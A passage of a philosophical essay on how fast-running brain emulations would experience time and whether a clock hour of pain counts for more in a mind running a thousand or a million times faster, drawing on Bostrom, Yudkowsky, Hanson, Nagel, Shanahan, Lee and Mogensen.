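Even a mind whose feelings kept pace with its thoughts would have to cope with living so long in so little clock time. At *k* = 1,000, it would experience about 83 years in a month. In the passage that Milan reproduces, Bostrom says that an emulation at *k* = 1,000,000 could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day (more precisely, about 900 years in eight hours). An emulation with a husband living at normal speed would come home from work about 900 years older, though only a day had passed for him.

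Vinge guessed that a human-level mind running a million times faster than its jailers would "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks at that speed is about 57,000 years. Later in the essay he wrote that any mind that stays at the same capacity would look more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person after a few thousand years, and at a million times normal speed, 3,000 years pass in 26 hours of outside time.

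He more likely meant that the emulation's habits would become fixed. It would tell the same stories, prefer the same books and react to each new problem as it had reacted to a similar one centuries before. Boredom might be a good sign, because it would show that the emulation still wanted something new. He can't have meant that the mind would literally repeat itself, because even if each of a brain's 100 trillion synapses had only two settings, the number of possible arrangements would have about 30 trillion digits.

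A brain that evolved for a life of several decades would probably forget most of a thousand-year life, and the woman might remember her first century no better than we remember being two. Forgetting would keep some things fresh, though. Engineers could give her more memory, but that would change the structure of her mind as well as its speed. Vinge thought a mind had to grow to live indefinitely, but he asked whether, once it had grown great enough, it could have any fellow-feeling with the mind it started as.

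In *The Age of Em*, Hanson worries less about boredom than about usefulness. He expects emulated workers ("ems") to gain decades or even centuries of experience before their minds become too inflexible to compete with younger ones, and then to retire to slower speeds. Most ems would be near the subjective age of peak productivity, which he puts at 50 or more. At a speedup of *k* = 1,000, a century-long career would take about five weeks of calendar time.

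The evidence for this inflexibility comes from people, whose brains age while they gain experience, so it's hard to tell which of the two makes older people slower to adapt. An emulation's brain need not age. Hanson may be right that experience alone makes a mind rigid, because each new skill has to fit in with everything already there, but nobody has been able to test that separately from aging. The ems might also need less flexibility than we do. Hanson expects their economy to double every month or so, which a worker at *k* = 1,000 would experience as about 83 years. Our economy doubles every 20 to 25 years, so her skills could stay useful for longer than a human's.

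Differences in speed would also separate people. Hanson predicts a class hierarchy based on processing speed. A ten-minute telephone call to a friend at normal speed would last a week for a fast em, and if the friend went to sleep before replying, the em would wait eleven months for an answer. She could slow down so that the call felt like an ordinary conversation, but her fast colleagues would live through a week during it. She would have to choose between keeping in touch with her friend and keeping in touch with her colleagues.

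These effects come from living a long time, and speed only makes them arrive sooner by the clock. An emulation at normal speed would face the same boredom and forgetting after a thousand calendar years. A fast mind could also avoid them by living briefly. Hanson expects most emulations to be temporary copies, deleted after a short task. A copy that runs at *k* = 1,000 for 30 seconds of clock time experiences about eight hours, which is too short for it to become mentally inflexible.

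### The bat and the lion

Some philosophers would object that we can't know what this would be like. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Thomas Nagel argued that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, and that we may be unable to know what that is like when the creature is very different from us. Bats, for example, find their way by listening to the echoes of their own cries. A person can imagine hanging upside down and catching insects in her mouth, but this tells her only what it would be like for *her* to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat.

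Nagel held that one person can know what another's experience is like if the two are similar enough for the first to take up the other's point of view. An emulation of a human at *k* = 1,000 meets this condition much better than a bat does. When she hears rain on her simulated roof, her brain goes through the same steps that ours does when we hear rain. If a uniform speed-up preserves experience, we already know what the rain sounds like to her.

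Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, considers minds much stranger than hers. He begins with Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we would not understand him, because we don't share his way of life. A mind significantly more sophisticated than ours might be harder to understand than the lion. Shanahan counts a mind as more sophisticated in this sense only if nobody could produce it just by making a human-level mind faster or larger, or by making more of them. He imagines human-level AIs living at high speed in a virtual utopia, treats whatever they could achieve as the limit of human-level progress, and is interested in what lies beyond that limit.

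Shanahan's example draws on the philosopher John Campbell's idea of creatures that often split in two and merge with one another. Each half inherits the original's memories, and a merged creature keeps as much as it can of both. In Shanahan's version, the creatures stay separate long enough between these events to form connected thoughts. He suggests that they would have little use for the idea of a lasting self. They might conclude only that there is thought, rather than "I think, therefore I am", as Descartes did. Shanahan believes that humans are stuck with a deep division between themselves and the world, and that faster brains would not remove it. He admits that we may not have the concepts to understand all the alternatives.

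The one possible exception he allows is that a few people may overcome the division after decades of mental training, as some Buddhists aim to do. An emulation at *k* = 1,000 could complete thirty years of meditation in eleven days. If the training works, speed could lead to one of Shanahan's stranger minds, but the training would have changed the mind's organisation along the way.

We can therefore know what each moment is like for a uniformly accelerated human, but not how much felt time a clock hour contains. With a bat or one of Campbell's creatures, we don't even know what the moments are like. Suppose a volunteer could run as a fast emulation for an hour and then return to normal speed with her memories intact. We would understand her account of six weeks in the simulated garden, but it wouldn't settle how long the hour had felt. If she could spend the hour as a bat instead, she might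 return with memories that her human brain couldn't make sense of.

A partial speed-up is harder to imagine than a uniform one, but easier than imagining being a bat. We know how a pounding heart feels and what it is like to think for 17 hours, but not what it is like to fit 17 hours of thinking into one wave of fear. A very long life would start out familiar but might gradually become less so. We could probably imagine the emulated woman's experience quite well on her first morning at *k* = 1,000,000, but by that evening she would have lived for centuries and might have become someone we couldn't understand.

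## Does a minute of pain count for more in a fast mind?

A toothache on the emulated woman's first morning would be a familiar kind of pain, however strange she had become by evening. Suppose it lasts one clock hour at *k* = 1,000, during which her brain does six weeks' worth of processing. The hour might be as bad for her as an hour of toothache is for us, or as bad as six weeks of it.

Most writers who have considered such cases choose the six weeks. The best-known form of this view is Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's principle of subjective duration, which says that when the length of an experience matters in itself, its subjective length is what counts. One of their examples is a fast emulation who commits a crime and is sentenced to four years in prison. At *k* = 1,000, four years by the prison clock would contain 4,000 years of processing, while four subjective years would take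 about a day and a half.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not mean how long an experience *seems*. A stimulant can make an hour seem longer by making thoughts race, but they doubted that it lengthens subjective time, because the brain's basic operations probably keep their usual speed. Their measure is close to processing time. For a pain of constant intensity,

amount of pain = intensity × *k* × clock time.

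The rival view leaves out the *k*. Bostrom and Yudkowsky stated their principle without arguing for it. Writers on the matter usually do the same, according to *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The answer affects how strong a fast mind's moral claims are. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider digital minds with far stronger claims to resources than any human has, and Mogensen points out that their argument relies partly on measuring good and bad experiences by felt duration. The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley worry that a fairly small number of fast digital minds could suffer more than all living creatures. By the formula above, 8,000 emulations in pain at *k* = 1,000,000 would suffer as much in an hour as eight billion people in equally intense pain.

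In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people who work on digital minds, AI, philosophy or forecasting. Most doubted that minds with over a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare would contribute much to total welfare within ten years of the first digital mind. But the median forecast was that digital minds could together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years, so the participants probably expected many ordinary minds rather than a few extraordinary ones. Caviola and Saad asked them to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system, not a brain emulation, and warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think the subject is important.

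### An hour at double speed

Lee illustrates the appeal of the common view with a choice between two sessions of pain. Both last an hour by the clock and are equally intense at every moment. Just before one of them, someone doubles the speed of all processing in your brain, so that the hour will feel just like two ordinary hours of pain. Lee says the commonsense choice is the other session. He thinks we'd have a reason to prefer the subjectively shorter pain even if it lasted much longer by the clock, though a long pain might be inconvenient because it takes up the day.

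*The Subject in Subjective Time* applies the same thought to a whole life. In its example, somebody lifts a headset off you in an arcade, and you remember that your life so far has been a game that ran your brain very fast for a few minutes. It would be hard to accept that everything you had loved and suffered counted for only a few minutes' worth. But you would feel the same if the machine had given you false memories of a life you never lived, and the thesis admits that this makes the intuition hard to tell apart from a delusion. It still rejects swapping one second of agony for half a second that feels like a million years, and few people would make that swap.

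Jason Schukraft, whose estimates for animals came up earlier, argues by analogy. Two people can get the same electric shock and feel different amounts of pain, and the pain matters morally, not the strength of the current. He sees no reason to treat duration differently. In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a summary of his paper for a general audience, Mogensen replies that the analogy supports a weaker claim. If you touch a hot stove, what matters is how long the burning sensation lasts afterwards, not how long your hand was on the metal, and a clock can measure that. This seems to me the right answer to Schukraft, but it doesn't address Lee's choice, because the sensations there are equally long by the clock.

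### Does faster thought make pain worse?

Mogensen asks what felt duration consists in, and then whether that could make a pain worse. He first sets aside judged duration, because someone who is in pain for six minutes but always believes afterward that it lasted five is no better off for her mistake.

Mogensen then takes up cognitivism, the view that time feels slow when thoughts speed up relative to events. Suppose two people have the same burn for the same minute, but one of them has twice as many thoughts and memories in that time. Mogensen sees no reason to think that this alone makes her pain worse. Her extra thoughts may well be full of dread, and he accepts that dread and attention can make pain worse, but he thinks they do so by making it more intense. The question is whether speed matters when intensity stays the same.

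One could object that pain also sounds unimportant when a neuroscientist describes it as cells firing, yet it matters. Mogensen answers that cognitivists explain felt duration in terms of things we experience ourselves, such as thoughts and imaginings. If we don't care about duration described this way, our indifference is better informed than indifference to a list of firing cells.

*The Subject in Subjective Time* suggests that the speed of the part of you that has experiences might matter, even if the speed of idle thoughts doesn't. If most of your thoughts sped up, you'd have a racing mind, which is an ordinary experience. But if somebody accelerated your mental processes one at a time, at some point the world would start to look slow, and the process accelerated at that point would be, roughly, the part that has the experiences. Nobody knows whether the mind contains a separable part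 of this kind.

A simpler problem is that the burn example speeds up only the thoughts, whereas the emulated woman's pain speeds up too. If her tooth throbs once a second by her simulated clock, an hour of outside time at *k* = 1,000 contains 3.6 million throbs instead of 3,600. Someone who agrees that extra thoughts are irrelevant to pain may still care about extra throbs. The other side will reply that each throb lasts a thousandth as long, so she spends the same total time throbbing. Mogensen's argument about thoughts doesn't settle whether the number of throbs matters.

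### Counting frames of pain

If experience comes in frames, the case for the common view looks straightforward. Each frame of pain is one unit, and the fast mind has a thousand times as many frames in an hour, so its hour of pain is a thousand times worse.

Mogensen objects that nothing in the nature of consciousness requires frames. Even if our consciousness has them, a mind with continuous experience seems possible, and anyone who counts pain in frames must say how many its minute of pain contains. The number might be undefined, infinite, or one for each unbroken stretch of consciousness. All three answers lead to absurd comparisons. If the third were right, a continuous mind that woke up, hurt for eight hours and passed out again would be no worse off than one that hurt for a second. A defender could count frames in minds that have them and use clock time for minds that don't, but would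 then have no way to compare the two.

So the number of frames can't be basic, and there has to be some further reason why dividing a pain more finely makes it worse. Mogensen considers two candidates. The first starts from the claim, which some philosophers accept, that badness rises faster than intensity. Suppose that badness is the square of intensity, and that a pain switches rapidly between intensities of 2 and 8. A mind with slow frames might feel only the average, 5, with a badness of 25. A mind with faster frames would feel both levels, with an average badness of

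(2² + 8²) ÷ 2 = 34.

The faster mind is then worse off by about a third. Nobody knows whether slow frames average pain this way, and the explanation fails for a steady ache, which has no ups and downs to reveal. It would also fail for the emulated woman if her simulated tooth had sped up with her, since each frame would contain the same pain as at normal speed.

### Pain with gaps in it

The second candidate is stranger. Suppose that consciousness is not on all the time. Each conscious percept lasts *x* milliseconds, followed by *y* milliseconds of unconsciousness that nobody notices. A person in pain for an hour is then actually in pain for only part of it:

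share of the time in pain = *x* ÷ (*x* + *y*).

If percepts come more often while each keeps its length, the gaps shrink and more of the hour fills up with pain, which is surely worse. But the share can't rise above one. The most that speed can do is to multiply the pain by

(*x* + *y*) ÷ *x* = 1 + *y*/*x*.

If percepts and gaps are equally long, the pain can at most double, no matter how fast the mind runs. The table shows what larger increases would require of an ordinary person awake 16 hours a day.

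| Gap compared with percept | Greatest possible increase | Truly conscious time in a waking day at normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| The same length | 2 times | 8 hours |
| 9 times as long | 10 times | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| 999 times as long | 1,000 times | 58 seconds |
| 999,999 times as long | 1,000,000 times | 0.06 seconds |

Speed could make a pain a million times worse only if we were all unconscious for almost our entire lives. An 80-year life would then contain 28 minutes of experience. If one percept began every 450 milliseconds, as in the experiments with displaced lines, each would last less than half a millionth of a second, far shorter than a single nerve impulse.

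Even these figures overstate how much a minute of pain counts in a fast mind. The formula assumes that percepts stay the same length when they become more frequent, and Mogensen says he knows of no reason to expect that. In a uniform speed-up they get shorter, because whatever produces them speeds up too. If the woman's percepts and gaps each last 200 milliseconds at normal speed, each lasts 0.2 milliseconds at *k* = 1,000. She is conscious for half of the hour in both cases, so on the gap model her hour of toothache is no worse than ours.

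Mogensen's main objection to the gap model is that accepting it means giving up the view it was meant to support. On this model, the extra pain is bad because it fills more *clock* time, and felt duration plays no part.

The model could still support the common view if percepts took no time. One could then only count them, and twice as many would be twice as bad, with no upper limit. *The Subject in Subjective Time* attributes this possibility to Michael St. Jules but finds it unlikely. A single nerve impulse takes about a millisecond, so it is hard to see how a brain could produce an experience in no time.

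### Simone and her copies

For many people, the most persuasive argument for the common view comes from simulation. In Mogensen's version, tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from birth to death. Engineers later use the recordings to simulate her whole life on a computer several times. Some runs take decades and others less than an hour. If she lived to 80, a one-hour run has a *k* of about 700,000.

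If the simulations are conscious, every copy has the same joys and toothaches in the same order, and no copy can tell how fast she is running. All these lives therefore seem equally good, at least as far as feelings go. Since they differ enormously in clock time, clock time can't be what matters.

Mogensen doubts the first step, that the lives are equally good. One reason to believe it is that the copies' experiences are indistinguishable to the people who have them. But "indistinguishable" needs a careful definition. Compare six minutes of pain with one minute of pain plus a false memory of the previous five. At the end the two are indistinguishable, yet the first is clearly worse. So indistinguishable experiences have to match all the way through, and checking this requires deciding which moment of one corresponds to which moment of the other.

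Pairing moments by clock time gives the wrong result for the common view, because thirty minutes into the one-hour run Simone's copy is 40 years old, while thirty minutes into an 80-year run she is a newborn. Pairing moments by subjective time makes the copies match, but it assumes that subjective time is the right way to line up two lives, which the argument was supposed to show.

The remaining option is to say that two experiences are indistinguishable if there is *some* way of pairing their moments so that the subject can't tell any pair apart. Mogensen refutes this with a very simple mind. It has no memory beyond a few milliseconds, and it feels a constant pain for exactly one second, then ceases to exist. A second mind feels the same pain for two seconds. Pair each moment *t* of the short pain with the moment

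*f*(*t*) = 2*t*

of the long one, so that 0.3 seconds goes with 0.6, and 0.5 with 1. Every pair matches perfectly, because the pain never changes. By the proposed definition the two pains are indistinguishable, but two seconds of pain are surely worse than one.

I think this argument succeeds against the claim that indistinguishable pains are always equally bad, but it is weaker against the conclusion about Simone. The two simple minds run at the same speed, so the second goes through twice as much processing as the first and is worse off on the common view too. Simone's copies all go through the same processing, so a defender of the conclusion can appeal to that instead of to what the copies could tell apart.

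The other reason for thinking the lives equally good is that every run carries out the same computation. Mogensen replies that clock time may still matter to a life even though the standard model of computation leaves it out.

### Lee's paradox

Pairing moments is a problem for Lee as well. He imagines that Quickly and Slowly, his two people for whom events seem to happen at different speeds, each feel five minutes of equally intense pain. At every moment Slowly's pain is just like Quickly's. If the atomic view is right, a long pain is nothing more than its moments. So Lee concludes that there may be no relevant difference between the two pains in themselves, even though time passes at half the rate for Slowly.

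The paradox also arises for one ordinary person. A 5-minute pain and a 15-minute pain of the same constant intensity match when each moment *t* of the first is paired with moment 3*t* of the second. If clock duration is not part of what a pain is like, which Lee accepts, then the two pains don't differ in what they are like. But hardly anyone can believe that it makes no difference which of them you get.

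The difference can't lie in how long the pain seems afterwards either, though Lee thinks this is the only felt duration a long experience has. He notes that some anaesthetics are said to stop patients from remembering pain, not from feeling it, and most of us find that disturbing. Likewise, a promise that your pain would seem very short in retrospect would hardly make you dread it less. Lee therefore suspects that our preferences about amounts of pain have no proper basis and may need revising. He adds that this would affect almost every theory of what is good for people, since nearly all of them give some weight to pain and pleasure.

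A less drastic response is to reject the argument's assumption that one pain can be worse than another only if it feels different. Mogensen's example of one-second and two-second pains suggests that a pain can be worse simply because there is more of it. But "more" could mean more clock time or more processing, and the longer pain has more of both in Mogensen's example and in Lee's example of 5-minute and 15-minute pains.

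### Same events, different speeds

To separate the two, we need a case where the processing is the same and only the clock time differs. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to Mogensen, proposed one that doesn't involve computers. Two identical brains go through the same physical events, but in one, signals travel twice as fast and the pauses between firings are half as long, so everything takes half the time. The reader thought any plausible theory should give the two stretches of experience the same value.

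Mogensen answered that a theory that lists events in order but ignores their timing is as incomplete as the standard model of computation. He conceded that this was no positive argument against equal value and showed only that one reason for believing in it is bad. So the case of the two brains leaves a direct clash of intuitions. It is a purer test than Simone's because nobody can avoid it by denying that computers are conscious. The same reader pointed out that speed may matter much less on theories where a good life consists in getting what you want, since a wish for your children to be happy doesn't become a thousand times more important because you think a thousand times faster.

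A commenter on *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* argued that the delay added by slowing a processor's clock has no more moral weight than a period of unconsciousness, such as dreamless sleep. A processor takes a step each time its clock ticks. Signals run through the circuits and settle before the next tick. Slowing the clock only lengthens the idle time after they settle, and the signals themselves travel as fast as before.

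Suppose the signals need a billionth of a second to settle after each tick, and a simulated hour of toothache takes 3.6 billion ticks. At a billion ticks a second, the run takes 3.6 seconds and the circuits never wait. At a million ticks a second, it takes an hour, but the circuits are active for only 3.6 seconds. If nothing is felt while they wait, both runs contain 3.6 seconds of pain, and even someone who measures pain by the clock should call them equally bad. This is the gap model again, with each gap 999 times as long as the active period. Such gaps would be very implausible in a brain but are easy to arrange in a machine.

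The argument applies only to speed-ups that come from removing waits. Engineers could also speed up a mind by using faster circuits or running more of them at once, which would shorten the activity itself, as in the two brains. The argument also assumes that a waiting circuit feels nothing. If a machine held each conscious content until the next arrived, like the liquid crystal screen in Mogensen's comparison, the slow run would be an hour of pain after all.

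*The Subject in Subjective Time* offers a different justification for counting processing. One can think of people as containers that hold pain and pleasure, and then it is natural to add up what they hold from moment to moment. Or one can start with the person, and ask how much pain happens to how much of her. Write *E*(*t*) for how good or bad the experience is at clock time *t*, and *T*(*t*) for how far her mental life has progressed by then. The first approach gives the total ∫ *E*(*t*) d*t*, and the second gives

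∫ *E*(*t*) × *T*′(*t*) d*t*,

where *T*′ is the rate of progress. For a mind that runs steadily at *k* times normal speed, *T*′ is *k*, so the second total is *k* times the first. Mogensen's objection, as the thesis reports it, is that we may be our feelings rather than our thoughts, and then the progress of our thoughts is the wrong thing to measure.

The thesis responds by comparing experience to a hormone. If a brain uses up a certain quantity of a hormone, nobody says it used more because it took longer, and the same should hold for experience. But plenty of ordinary quantities do depend on clock time. A lamp that burns for two hours has been on for twice as long as one that burns for one, whatever else happened in the room. The dispute is over whether pain is more like the quantity of hormone or the time the lamp was on.

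### What each side must accept at *k* = 1,000

The two measures give very different results for the emulated woman. The second row of the table includes the case where she runs a thousand times slower than normal, because any rule for fast minds should also work for slow ones.

| Case | Counts as, by processing | Counts as, by the clock |
|---|---|---|
| A headache that lasts ten minutes by her simulated clock, at *k* = 1,000 | 10 minutes | 0.6 seconds |
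| The same headache at *k* = 0.001 | 10 minutes | Nearly 7 days |
| One clock hour of toothache at *k* = 1,000 | 42 days | 1 hour |
| Eighty happy years at *k* = 1,000 | 80 years | 29 days |

Someone who counts processing has to accept that one emulation with a headache can take priority over 999 people with equally bad headaches, if a doctor has time to help only one side within the hour. They also need a unit of processing, and the natural one is the time an ordinary brain would need to do it. Counting the computer's steps wouldn't work, because a programmer could double the number by making each step half as long, and this surely wouldn't double the pain. But the ordinary-brain standard exists only for emulations, so there may be no way to apply the principle to the machine-learning systems in Caviola and Saad's survey.

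Counting clock time leads to conclusions that I find harder to believe. Suppose the woman needs half an hour of simulated surgery and there is no anaesthetic. A surgeon who counts clock time could run her at *k* = 1,000, so that the operation took 1.8 seconds, and would have to regard this as almost as good as a painkiller. But she would scream and beg for half an hour by her own clock, and remember all of it. On the same view, engineers could make her happy life twice as good by running it at half the speed, although neither she nor anyone in her simulated world could notice the improvement. A defender might say that these cases only seem absurd because we imagine going through them at our own speed.

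Mogensen doesn't have to accept all this, because he argues against felt duration, not for clock time. He says he hasn't proved that there is no better theory of felt duration, and he presents his paper as a challenge to find one. Someone who counts processing doesn't need such a theory, because they need to claim only that more of the fast mind's life takes place in the same time, not that anything *feels* longer to it.

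Being undecided doesn't make the choice go away. In *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen puts the chance of morally relevant differences between animals' rates of experience at 10 to 30 per cent, compared with Schukraft's 70, and says that his figure isn't very stable. Suppose someone gives a 20 per cent chance to the view that processing is what counts for emulations, and 80 per cent to the clock. If an hour of human pain counts as 1, the expected badness of an hour at *k* = 1,000 is

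0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 1 ≈ 201.

But they could just as well let the *emulation's* hour count as 1. The human hour is then worth 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 1 ≈ 0.8, which makes the emulation's pain only 1.25 times as bad. The probabilities are the same in both calculations, and neither view determines which unit to use.
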